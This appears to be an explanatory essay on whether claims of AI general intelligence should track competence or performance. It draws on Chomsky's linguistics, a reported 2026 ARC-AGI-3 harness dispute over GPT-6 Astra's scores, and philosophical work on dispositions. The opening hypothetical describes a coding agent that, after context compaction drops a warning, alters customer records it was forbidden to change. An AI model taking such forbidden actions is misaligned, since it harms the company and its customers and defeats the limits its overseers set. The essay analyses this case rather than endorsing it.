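# Should claims of general intelligence track underlying competence or observed performance?

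## What is the difference between competence and performance?

Competence and performance are terms from linguistics and psychology. A system's competence is its capacity to meet some standard of success on a task under suitable conditions. Its performance is how well its behaviour meets that standard on a given occasion, under whatever conditions hold at the time. People's performance often does not match their competence. Researchers now use the same terms to argue about artificial intelligence (AI), especially about what sort of failure would show that a machine lacks general intelligence.

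The machines at issue are mostly language models, which are neural networks trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. A model works in tokens, each a word or part of one. As Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), it generates text by predicting a token, adding it to the sequence and using the longer sequence as its next input. The context window is the stretch of text, counted in tokens, that the model can take into account at once. The intermediate steps a model writes out before its answer are called its chain of thought, and they also take up room in the window.

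To get a model to act over many steps, engineers wrap it in a harness, the software that controls its tools, its memory between steps and its context. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but it usually means a machine that can do the full range of mental work that people do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and tests, reserves the top of one scale for an agent that can do every human cognitive task in every domain.

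Suppose a company asks an agent to reorganise a large body of code and tells it never to alter the customer records. The agent works well until its history nearly fills the context window. The harness then compacts the history, replacing it with a shorter summary, and the model receives only the summary from then on. The summary omits the warning about the customer records, and twenty minutes later the agent alters them. Coding agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex all do some version of this compaction, typically once the history passes a threshold such as 95% of the window. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) identifies replacing the history with a summary as a new source of failure.

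If a model stops following a warning once the warning leaves its context window, the lapse doesn't seem to count against the model's general intelligence, because the model complied for as long as it had the warning. But an employer who hires an intelligent person expects them to remember an important instruction for a few hours, and by that standard the lapse does seem to count.

### Chomsky and the ideal speaker

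Linguists had a similar argument about people sixty years ago. It was Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), who defined competence as "the speaker-hearer's knowledge of his language" and performance as "the actual use of language in concrete situations". Linguistic theory, he held, describes an ideal speaker-listener in a perfectly uniform community, someone who knows the language perfectly and whom certain "grammatically irrelevant conditions" do not affect. Memory limitations come first on his list of these conditions, ahead of distractions, shifts of attention and interest, and plain errors. Only for such an ideal speaker would performance directly reflect competence. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, and the linguist has to work out from that untidy record which rules the speaker has mastered. (So, Chomsky adds, does the child who is learning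 the language.)

Chomsky used "competence" to mean a speaker's knowledge of their language, and he warned repeatedly against mistaking a grammar for a model of a speaker. A grammar specifies which sentences belong to the language and what structure each has. A theory of performance has to explain how people produce or recognise those sentences.

Chomsky called memory limitations "grammatically irrelevant" because they do not affect what the rules of a language are. This does not imply that memory is irrelevant to how intelligent a speaker is, and Chomsky did not claim that it was. Anyone who applies his distinction to claims about general intelligence therefore needs a separate argument for leaving memory out.

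### What the grammar allows and no listener can follow

The standard illustration is centre-embedding, the placing of one clause in the middle of another. At one level it gives no trouble:

*The key that the guard lost was brass.*

English has a rule that lets a clause follow a noun. Since the new clause contains a noun of its own, the rule can apply again inside its own output:

*The key that the guard that the prisoner bribed lost was brass.*

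Most readers will want a second look at that. A third application gives:

*The key that the guard that the prisoner that the judge sentenced bribed lost was brass.*

Hardly anyone can follow this by ear, and yet it breaks no rule. The judge sentenced the prisoner, the prisoner bribed the guard, the guard lost the key, and the key was brass. Four nouns pile up before the first verb arrives, and the listener must hold them all and then match them to their verbs in reverse order. With pencil and paper the matching is easy. So is the same content when each clause trails after the last: *The judge sentenced the prisoner that bribed the guard that lost the key that was brass.*

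In Chomsky's terms, the triple embedding is grammatical but not acceptable, and acceptability belongs to performance. He argued against writing a grammar that stops at two levels, because a cap on how often a rule may reapply would not exclude all the unacceptable sentences. Several different rules that each apply once can produce sentences that are equally unacceptable and have the same overall shape.

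In *Finitary Models of Language Users* (1963), Chomsky and the psychologist George Miller had already worked out how a finite creature could possess such a grammar. They modelled the listener as a device that stores the grammar's rules and has a limited amount of computing space, *m*, in which to apply them. For context-free grammars, whose rules rewrite a symbol without regard to its neighbours, they described a mechanical procedure that takes the grammar and *m* and produces a device that can analyse any sentence whose degree of self-embedding is no greater than *m*. The degree of self-embedding is, roughly, the number of times a phrase sits inside another phrase of the same type with material on both sides of it. With a larger *m*, the device can analyse sentences with deeper self-embedding using the same rules. Miller and Chomsky acknowledged that the grammar of a natural language is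 not really context-free, but expected their conclusions to hold for a more accurate grammar.

Miller and Chomsky then compared M with a second device, M*, designed to handle only the sentences that M can manage in its limited memory. Nobody could tell the two apart from the outside. But if both are given more memory, M improves without further instruction, while M* doesn't improve until somebody redesigns it. Similarly, a person may know the rules of arithmetic perfectly and still be unable to do many sums in his head. Miller and Chomsky concluded that only M is of psychological interest, because people do improve when they get memory aids.

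The comparison gives experimenters a way to test competence. If a system has the competence but lacks the memory, it should succeed once it is given the memory. The obvious test for the coding agent is to put the warning back into its context window and rerun the afternoon's work.

### Does the distinction protect a theory from the evidence?

Critics have long complained that the distinction between competence and performance protects grammars from counterevidence. If speakers accept a sentence that the grammar generates, the linguist counts this as evidence for the grammar, but if they reject it, the linguist blames memory or inattention. Christiansen (1994), in *Infinite Languages, Finite Minds*, argued against the distinction. He proposed that recurrent neural networks, finite devices that carry a running state from one word to the next, are probably powerful enough to model how people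 acquire and process linguistic structure. If he is right, the limits on the sentences people can process may belong to the language system itself, and there may be no unlimited grammar underlying it.

The reply is that the memory explanation can be tested. Chomsky pointed to a mathematical result that a device with bounded memory can in principle accept sentences of any length if they branch only to the left or only to the right, but nested sentences eventually exceed its memory. So if memory is the limit, *my neighbour's cousin's dentist's dog* should stay manageable as it lengthens, and the brass key sentence should not. That is roughly what listeners find. If people had found long sentences of every shape equally hard, the memory explanation would have failed.

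Some appeals to performance have weaker support. Chomsky also thought that embedding a phrase in another of its own type is harder to understand than other kinds of nesting, which finite memory alone does not explain. He suggested that listeners have difficulty starting a mental procedure while they are already running it. This is plausible, and he acknowledged that the fact to be explained was itself uncertain, but the critics have a point that such a hypothesis needs support from something other than the sentences that prompted it.

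Two later works defend the distinction more generally. Dupre (2021) argues that linguists can sort observations into those that reflect competence and those that reflect performance only if they take their theories to describe something psychologically real. On that assumption, the sorting can be right or wrong. *Pullum on the competence-performance distinction* (2015), a post on the blog Faculty of Language, claims to see no reason for the controversy, since statistical theories of cognition routinely separate the space of hypotheses from the probabilities assigned to them without objection. That is true, but the complaint is more about abuse of the distinction than its existence. The best protection against abuse is still the sort of prediction that Miller and Chomsky made, in which the theorist says which aid should restore the performance and someone then tests this by supplying the aid.

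### From speakers to machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applied the distinction to AI, chiefly to programs that classify images. These programs make some very strange mistakes, and Firestone thought researchers had been too quick to infer from them that nothing humanlike was going on inside. Psychologists who study infants and animals have learned to ask first whether the test was fair. For example, babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported. Firestone concludes that the babies know about falling but have poor control of their hands.

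He recommended putting people and programs under the same constraints and then comparing them again. Tiny alterations to a picture, invisible to people, can make a program mistake a cat for a dog. In one experiment he describes, researchers passed pictures through a model of the human retina before they reached the programs, so an alteration had to survive blurring to work. The alterations that succeeded also looked doglike to people and fooled them at a brief glance. In another experiment, Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that a program had confidently labelled as familiar objects. The program could answer only from a fixed list of labels, so they gave people a short list too, and people picked the program's label more often than chance.

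Fair tests can also confirm a difference in competence. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers tried teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, to sign. He learned some vocabulary but never acquired the syntax. Firestone's example from AI is judging whether two shapes are the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best of the image networks tested was not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone found that eyesight, labels and choice of task could not plausibly explain the failure, and concluded that those networks lacked some underlying competence.

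Firestone defines competence as what a system knows, but it is disputed whether language models can be said to "know" anything. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) instead define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. This is an improvement, because one can ask about a model's competence without first settling whether it has knowledge or a mind. But "ideal" is too permissive, since even a very simple machine can do a great deal with ideal amounts of memory and time. "Suitable" is safer, although someone must still decide which conditions are suitable, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that decision.

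Performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats on an exam may do well without knowing the material, while one who panics may do badly despite knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that people who study language models worry almost exclusively about the first kind of error. That worry is reasonable, because a model may have seen the test questions in its training data or learned a superficial pattern that correlates with the right answers. But a model may also have the competence and fail because of an auxiliary factor, meaning something that affects the result without being part of the competence under test. Millière and Buckner call performance "at best defeasible evidence" of competence, meaning evidence that further facts may overturn. Some linguists have even used the distinction to dismiss language models altogether, as mere records of usage that can teach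 us nothing about linguistic competence. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, considers this conclusion premature.

Failures and successes don't always deserve equal suspicion. Anyone can claim a hidden competence in anything, but the claim becomes worth considering when someone can name the obstacle, as the anxious student's teacher can, and when removing it improves performance.

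### Which of the two should a claim of general intelligence track?

The coding agent's obstacle is context length, which Van Duijn and colleagues list, along with prompt format, among the factors that can affect a language model's performance. They compare the context window to working memory. They also ask what exactly one is assessing. In the example, the agent, which is the model together with its harness, lost a warning, but the bare model never disregarded one that was in its context.

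One view is that claims of general intelligence should track competence. Its supporters can point out that nobody thinks less of a mathematician for needing paper to multiply two ten-digit numbers, and that it would be odd to judge a machine more strictly. Firestone remarks that a small child would almost certainly do badly on the behavioural part of a well-known test of how brainlike a system is, despite having a human brain. Competence also carries over to new conditions. An engineer who knows that an agent complies with any instruction in its context window, rather than only that it failed one afternoon, knows what to repair and can expect the repair to work. However, nearly any system qualifies as generally intelligent if enough of its failures are excused with "if only it had", so a claim about competence is worth little unless it states the conditions it assumes.

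The other view is that claims of general intelligence should track performance, because that is what people actually get from a machine. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes this view by writing the claim as AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*), where *A* is the system, *T* the collection of tasks, *μ* the distribution over those tasks, *Π* the way of judging performance and *B* the resource budget. On this account, a claim that leaves these out is undefined rather than false. (The paper calls what it defines "competence", but most of this literature would call a score under a fixed budget performance.) *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) makes a similar point about engineering. It warns that an advertised context window is only the number of tokens a system accepts, and that finding a fact in the text, combining several facts and reasoning over them may each fail at a different length.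 It therefore recommends that every claim about long contexts name the task, the measure and the hardware. The drawback of this approach is that a result holds only for the conditions of the test, so if the harness changes, the claim no longer applies, even if the model is the same. A record of performance also cannot, by itself, distinguish a system that cheated from one that has the ability being tested.

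The two camps are closer than this suggests. Hardly anyone on the performance side cares about just one run, and the competence side still needs runs as evidence. They could agree on everything that happened to the customer records and on what would have happened with a longer window, but they would still dispute whether the window and the summariser are parts of the agent or only circumstances in which it had to work.

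## Why did one AI model score both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same test?

In 2026, a public dispute over puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3 raised the question of what counts as part of an agent and what counts as part of its circumstances. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that builds tests of general intelligence, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on the games with two harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% with one and 99.9% with the other. The harnesses differed mainly in how much of its earlier work Astra could still use when choosing its next move.

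### Unfamiliar games, scored by economy of moves

The foundation's own studio made the test's 135 games, which its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes. Each game shows a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player gets a few keys, sometimes a click, and no instructions, and must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine mechanics the player should have worked out by then. Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the semi-private set, and keeps the remaining 55 for its competition.

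A score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is *h* moves and the model takes *a*, the level's score is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 115%. A model that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. Level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 three times as much, and so on, and a game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels that the model finished. Reasoning and tool calls don't count as moves, so a model can reason at length without lowering its score. Forgetting a rule does lower the score if the model needs extra moves to rediscover it. A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline for this reason scores only 25% on the level.

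ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes the study behind the baseline, which tested 458 members of the public at a test centre in San Francisco. Each participant had a 90-minute session, one attempt at each game and no more information than a model gets. A game stayed in the test only if at least two people finished it. ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the baseline, but switched to the median player among those who completed the level because one lucky early choice could set the standard for everyone. That median excludes people who got stuck. All ten players finished the public game r11l, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35.

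So 100% is not the score of an average person. The forum user momom2 objects that this scoring method guarantees humans high marks and penalizes anything that performs worse. The objection somewhat weakens headlines about "human level", but it does not affect the harness dispute, because both of Astra's scores use the same baseline.

### What OpenAI changed in July

When the test came out in March 2026, the leading models all scored below 1%. In May, ARC Prize published *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, for which its staff used coding agents to review 160 replays and reasoning traces, then checked the findings by hand. They concluded that the models noticed what an action did but failed to turn it into a rule of the game. The models also mistook the games for familiar ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and could win a level without learning from it. In one game, Anthropic's Opus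 4.7 discovered an important new mechanic at step 227 but still went on to imagine rules that didn't exist. ARC Prize was inferring competence from performance, and it assumed that the test conditions were suitable.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, officially scored 7.8%. This puzzled the company, since Sol had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten *Pokémon FireRed*, so its researchers looked at Sol's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the private messages in which Sol does its thinking before each visible reply. After every move, Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A grid takes up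 4,096 characters at one per cell, so the history had room for about 40 grids.

The researchers first turned on retained reasoning, which keeps the private messages from one step to the next. Sol then spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. Next, they replaced the dropping of old messages with compaction, at a limit of 175,000 tokens. This is roughly the same length as the old limit, because OpenAI's models use one token per character for these grids. With both settings on, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

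Since OpenAI published scores only for the two settings together, its experiment can't show how much each contributed. The 38.3% also isn't comparable with official scores, which come from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* based its headline on comparing that score with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but the two models had played different games. There is no reliable way to convert one kind of score into the other. The foundation's paper calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes the public games as harder than the semi-private set.

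### Astra under both harnesses

By September ARC Prize had two official harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. It carries forward the model's visible replies, in which the model can write notes to itself, but not its private reasoning. The Provider Adapter uses the context features that each model's developer designed, which for Astra means retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies:

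| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

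The 62.7% and 99.9% scores are the best results from each harness, and they come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 80 at "low". The adapter also cost less at every setting. Astra at "max" with the adapter used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

Astra was slower with the Standard harness and also left many games unfinished. Across the public and semi-private sets, ARC Prize counted 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. The maximum was 480 (80 games at six settings), and Astra's scores with the adapter suggest that it solved nearly all the semi-private combinations.

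OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed Astra's 99.9% in the same row as Sol's 7.8% and explained in a footnote that Astra had run with two changed settings. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

### Why did "none" do so well?

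With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at "max" in the Standard harness. TNW concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. That is true for these games, but the result doesn't show that they require no reasoning. At "none", a model can still reason in its visible replies, and it can do a fair amount without writing out any steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task Astra can do without a written chain of thought, based on how long the same task takes people. Its estimate is in line with the 30 minutes that the UK's AI Security Institute found for mathematics. People who solved an ARC-AGI-3 game typically took about eight minutes, so Astra may need very little private reasoning to play well, provided it keeps what it has already found out.

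The same row is hard to explain by retained reasoning alone. If "none" really switches private reasoning off, the adapter had hardly any to retain, yet the score was 61 points higher than in the Standard harness. Most of that gain would then have to come from compaction or another difference in how the adapter presents the conversation.

Astra also scored twice as high at "none" as at "low" in the Standard harness, 35.2% against 17.5%, which is surprising because more reasoning should not make a model worse at puzzles. ARC Prize does not explain the gap, but the reason may be a line in the system prompt printed in its paper: "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." A model that cannot reason privately has to reason in its reply, which the harness keeps. At "low", the model can do a little private reasoning, which the harness discards. If this is the reason, Astra's visible replies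 should be longer and fuller at "none" than at "low", which can be checked in the replays ARC Prize publishes. The gap could also be chance, since ARC Prize runs each test only once, or the "none" setting may not do quite what its name implies.

*When the Harness Decides Success* (Lencevicius, 2026) later tested a different model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, on four of the games, changing the harness one component at a time. The gap between the two official harnesses was 63 points. Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closed 43% of the gap. Summaries plus the Standard harness's invitation to take notes closed 86%, without any retained reasoning. Summaries plus retained reasoning closed all of it. Notes and retained reasoning therefore seem to serve much the same purpose, which is to keep the model's conclusions available. These results come from single runs on four games, and the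 share attributed to retained reasoning comes from just one of them.

Lencevicius also built a simpler test to find out when forgetting matters. A small OpenAI model saw a fact early on and needed it much later to pick the right answer from ten options. It succeeded 200 times out of 200 with its full history, and also every time the harness had dropped the fact but the model could look it up again. When it couldn't look the fact up, it succeeded 15 times, about what guessing would give. A small Anthropic model showed the same pattern, except that it declined to guess and scored zero. In ARC-AGI-3 the grid shows the current position on every turn, but not what the player has inferred about the rules. Once those inferences are gone, the model can recover them only by experimenting again, which uses up moves.

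### Which harness is the fair one?

ARC Prize had three reasons for using a bare interface. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested those harnesses on the other games. With a custom harness, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that a score achieved with such a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who built the harness. A common interface also lets readers compare models from different companies. Finally, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down.

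OpenAI answers that no test measures a model in isolation. It trains its models to think in private messages that stay in the conversation, and it deploys them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. A test that deletes these messages measures the model under conditions that never occur in its training or use. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but its argument is good. An identical interface treats two models equally only if both depend equally on what it removes, and models differ in this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that compaction methods that discard more, for example by dropping the reasoning, lowered some models' scores by up to 20 points and made no difference to others.

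The Decoder reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize and designed the benchmark, ruled out harnesses that were built to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that every user of the developer's interface can turn on. He acknowledged that this could make comparisons uneven, since companies offer different settings, but he thought it acceptable if the settings and the cost are clearly reported. The testing policy now allows results from both harnesses under separate labels.

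Chollet's rule is sensible because it keeps out human knowledge of the games. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly satisfy it, since they preserve only what the model has already seen or worked out. But the rule is about where a setting came from, so we can't use it to decide whether the memory a setting provides should count as the model's own.

Tools raise a further difficulty. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness from researchers at Duke University that logs every move and grid and lets the model search the log by writing code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the same coding agent scored 18 points higher on average on the public games with the log than without it. GPT-5.5 reached 41.2% on the public games with PRO-LONG, but had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games in the official test. Astra wrote software for each game. In a maze game with guards,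 it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. That seems right, but a comparison with the human testers also counts against the Standard harness. It discards the model's reasoning between moves, while the testers remembered their thoughts from one key press to the next. According to its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to give people and machines exactly the same procedure. The Provider Adapter comes closest of the three setups because it keeps the model's reasoning without adding code, though a person's memory of a game is not a text transcript.

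### Did the Standard harness hide an ability?

Astra passed Miller and Chomsky's test. Its score rose almost to the maximum once it had the missing memory, and nobody had taught it anything about the games in between. On this evidence, it must already have been able to infer the rules of an unfamiliar game and act on them efficiently. But the two settings don't give every model a high score. Sol had both in July and reached only 38.3%, though on a different set of games, so some of what ARC Prize diagnosed in May was probably a real lack of competence in the earlier models.

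Memory is arguably part of the ability under test, since ARC-AGI-3 is about learning, its later levels build on earlier ones, and a player who can't hold on to a discovery has not fully learned the game. Writing down what you will need before you forget it is a real skill, and the Standard harness tests it. Astra has this skill to some degree. Its notes tracked objects, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it invented, and its score rose from 38.6% to 62.7% between medium and maximum effort. But this skill is different from working out a game, and the human baseline doesn't measure it, because no tester had to play while losing every thought they hadn't written down. Comparing Astra with people on this skill would require people to play under the same handicap.

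TNW treats the scores as belonging to different things, since "an assembled system" scored 99.9% and OpenAI sells a model. This distinction is useful for reporting scores, because a developer who calls Astra without the two settings should not expect results like the adapter's. It is less satisfactory as an account of what Astra can do. The 62.7% also belongs to an assembled system, whose harness deletes private reasoning, so neither number is the bare model's score. Any developer who uses OpenAI's interface has access to the adapter's features. And if every change of settings produced a new system with its own abilities, nobody could explain why the same weights do so much better once they are given their earlier conclusions.

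The 99.9% score is also weak evidence of performance on tasks where more than the final result matters. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* reports that summaries usually keep what an agent needs to finish its task but are more likely to lose the rules about how to do it, and that losing those rules may not change a benchmark score. An agent could get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 with compaction on and still lose the warning about the customer records.

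## What does it mean to have an ability that is not showing?

If Astra was already able to solve nearly all the games while it ran in the Standard harness, it had an ability that its circumstances kept from showing. Ordinary objects also have properties that are not showing. A wine glass is fragile even while it is safe in a cupboard, and sugar is soluble even while it is dry. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, because they are defined by what a thing would do in certain circumstances. It has proved surprisingly hard to say what it means to have a disposition, and the problems philosophers found with glasses and wires also arise with language models.

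Suppose a model reads 400 invoices, one at a time, and must then name the one supplier that billed twice for the same job. With its whole history available, it succeeds 95% of the time. But the harness deletes the first 200 invoices halfway through the task, so the model can find the duplicate only if both copies are in the second half. If the invoices arrive in random order, that happens about a quarter of the time. Is this model able to find a duplicate among 400 invoices?

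### Finks and masks

The obvious definition is that a thing has a disposition if it would respond in a certain way to a certain stimulus. A glass is fragile if it would break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this the simple conditional analysis and counts Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine among its supporters. In the invoice case, this analysis implies that the model lacks the ability, because it would usually fail if someone gave it the task.

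In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that senses the conductor and makes a live wire dead. The wire is live while nothing touches it, but no current would flow if a conductor did. The device can also do the reverse and make a dead wire live at the moment of contact. A fink is anything that adds or removes a disposition just when that disposition is tested.

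Something can also keep a disposition from showing without changing the object that has it. A carefully packed glass is still fragile, but it won't break if you hit the parcel. Mark Johnston called this masking, and Alexander Bird calls the interfering factor an antidote, as when a person swallows poison together with its remedy. Masks are common, since people pack the most fragile things most carefully.

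There are also mimics, which produce the response without the disposition. In one example, a man who hates styrofoam tears apart any styrofoam dish he hears being struck. The dish would end up broken if struck, but it isn't fragile.

Deleting the invoices is a mask. It doesn't change the model's weights, which are the numbers set in training that determine how the model computes.

### Lewis's repair and the packed glass

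In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), David Lewis tried to save the link between dispositions and conditionals. When a struck glass breaks, the blow and some property of the glass, such as its molecular structure, together cause the breaking. Lewis calls that property the causal basis of the glass's fragility, and he defines a disposition by what would happen if the object kept its causal basis. Take an object *x*, a stimulus *s* and a response *r*. On Lewis's analysis, *x* has the disposition to respond to *s* with *r* at a time *t* exactly when it has, at *t*, some intrinsic property *B* that meets a condition: if *x* underwent *s* and kept *B* for long enough, *s* and *B* together would cause *r* without help from any other intrinsic property of *x*.

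Requiring the object to keep *B* deals with finks, which remove a disposition when it is tested. Lewis imagines a sorcerer who watches over a glass and will make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is still fragile, because it would break if it were struck and kept its structure. *B* also has to be intrinsic, a property the glass has regardless of its surroundings. Otherwise, Willie, a weakling and pacifist, would count as dangerous because his very large brother hurts anyone who bothers him.

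Some philosophers doubted that a fink could act quickly enough. Lewis replied that breaking takes time, since tiny cracks have to accumulate, and that losing the basis partway stops the process. The deletion in the invoice task also interrupts a slow process, but it is not a fink because it doesn't remove *B*. *B* has to be a property that the model has when the task begins, and the model has no history then, so the history can't be part of *B*. The model's weights last through the whole task, even though it fails.

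The packed glass likewise fails to break while its structure stays intact, and this is the weak point of Lewis's analysis. Schlosser, in *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised*, agrees that the analysis handles finks but not masks, and proposes a modification. Lewis preferred to describe the stimulus more carefully. A poison is disposed to kill people who swallow it *without its antidote*, and the glass is disposed to break if struck *without packing*. He thought this might differ from talk of masks only in "styles of book-keeping". Described Lewis's way, the model is disposed to find the duplicate when it still has its history.

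That describes the model well, but the method has two drawbacks. First, it conflicts with Lewis's belief that two things with the same intrinsic properties, under the same laws of nature, have the same dispositions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, the packed glass may have an unpacked twin that is plainly disposed to break when struck, so the packed glass must have that disposition too, not just the more complicated one. Second, nobody can list every exception in advance. Critics complain that a catch-all such as "under standard conditions" makes the analysis empty, because it then amounts to claiming that the glass will break if struck unless it doesn't. The claim that a model can do something "under suitable conditions" is just as empty if the suitable conditions are whichever ones it succeeds in.

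### How many cases are enough?

In *On linking dispositions and conditionals* (2008), David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed replacing the single conditional with a proportion of cases. On their account, an object is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it. A case is a complete scenario that specifies everything that could affect the outcome. Most cases of striking a glass involve neither packing nor sorcerers, so the packed glass counts as fragile. The proposal also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no conditional can't do. It also avoids a problem that Manley and Wasserman call Achilles' heels, since a sturdy block doesn't count as fragile just because a blow at one exact angle would shatter it.

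This is a natural way to think about models, whose abilities come in degrees and whose test scores are already proportions. But in the invoice example, the answer depends on which cases are counted. If every case uses the harness that deletes half the history, the model succeeds in about 24% of them. If the cases cover all the harnesses people might reasonably use for this work, and most of those keep the history, the figure could be above 80%. Manley and Wasserman let the stimulus and the speaker's context determine which proportion is suitable.

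Critics of Manley and Wasserman have mostly worried about how to count cases. There are infinitely many ways to strike a glass, and it is unclear how to compare the sizes of infinite collections of cases. Vetter argues in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?* that each case would have to be maximally specific, more so than Manley and Wasserman suggest. Counting is easier for AI, since a tester can draw a finite sample from a stated range of tasks and harnesses, and most of the disagreement will be over what that range should be.

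### Abilities without opportunities

Philosophers distinguish between general and specific abilities, which suits the invoice model well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) illustrates the distinction with a trained tennis player. Standing at the service line with a racket and ball, she has the specific ability to serve because nothing prevents her from serving. Miles from any court and without a racket, she lacks the specific ability but keeps the general one. Similarly, it is natural to say that the model has the general ability to find the duplicate but lacks the specific ability in this harness.

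A general ability can still be narrow. Simon Kittle separates whether an agent has an opportunity now from how wide a range of opportunities she could use. A player who can serve only in still air on a well-kept court has a general ability even when she is at home in bed, but a very narrow one. Someone who hears that a model "has" an ability should also want to know how wide a range of conditions it can use that ability in.

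On the simplest analysis of ability, which resembles the simplest analysis of fragility, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. But a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses was still able to make it. The analysis can also attribute an ability to someone who lacks it. Keith Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological horror of red sweets, who would take one if she chose to but is unable to because she cannot bring herself to choose it.

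Michael Fara defines abilities as dispositions. On his account, a person is able to do A in circumstances C if and only if she is disposed to do A when she tries to do it in C. Because dispositions can be masked, abilities can be too. A gymnast who tries to do a handstand on the deck of a pitching boat and topples over is still able to do handstands. But *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster, 2017) shows that accounts of this kind inherit some of the problems of the conditional analysis they were meant to replace.

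Randolph Clarke has a more basic objection. If something in place would stop me from doing A, and I have no control over it, then in an ordinary sense I am unable to do A, whatever capacity I may have. Fara's defenders can reply that Clarke is talking about specific ability and Fara about general ability. This reply works, but Clarke is right that people often want to know about specific ability. A model's general ability is of little use to a company that needs its invoices checked this afternoon with the harness it has.

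### Can the mask be inside?

So far the mask has been outside the model, because the harness deleted the invoices. Suppose instead that the harness deletes nothing, but the model's context window holds only 200 invoices. The mask is now part of the model's design, and philosophers disagree sharply about whether a thing can have both a disposition and a built-in mask for it.

Handfield and Bird, in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks*, argue that an object can't have a disposition that something inside the object itself keeps from showing. Suppose a sorcerer, instead of watching over a glass, puts an enchantment inside it that would destroy the fragile structure as soon as anything struck the glass. They think this glass is not fragile. Their example of a mask involves lactase, the enzyme that digests the lactose in milk. Joon's body does not make lactase, so he sometimes stirs some into his drink.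 He is still lactose intolerant, and the drink contains the antidote. Jim's gut makes lactase, which does the same job, but nobody would describe Jim as a lactose-intolerant man whose gut masks the condition.

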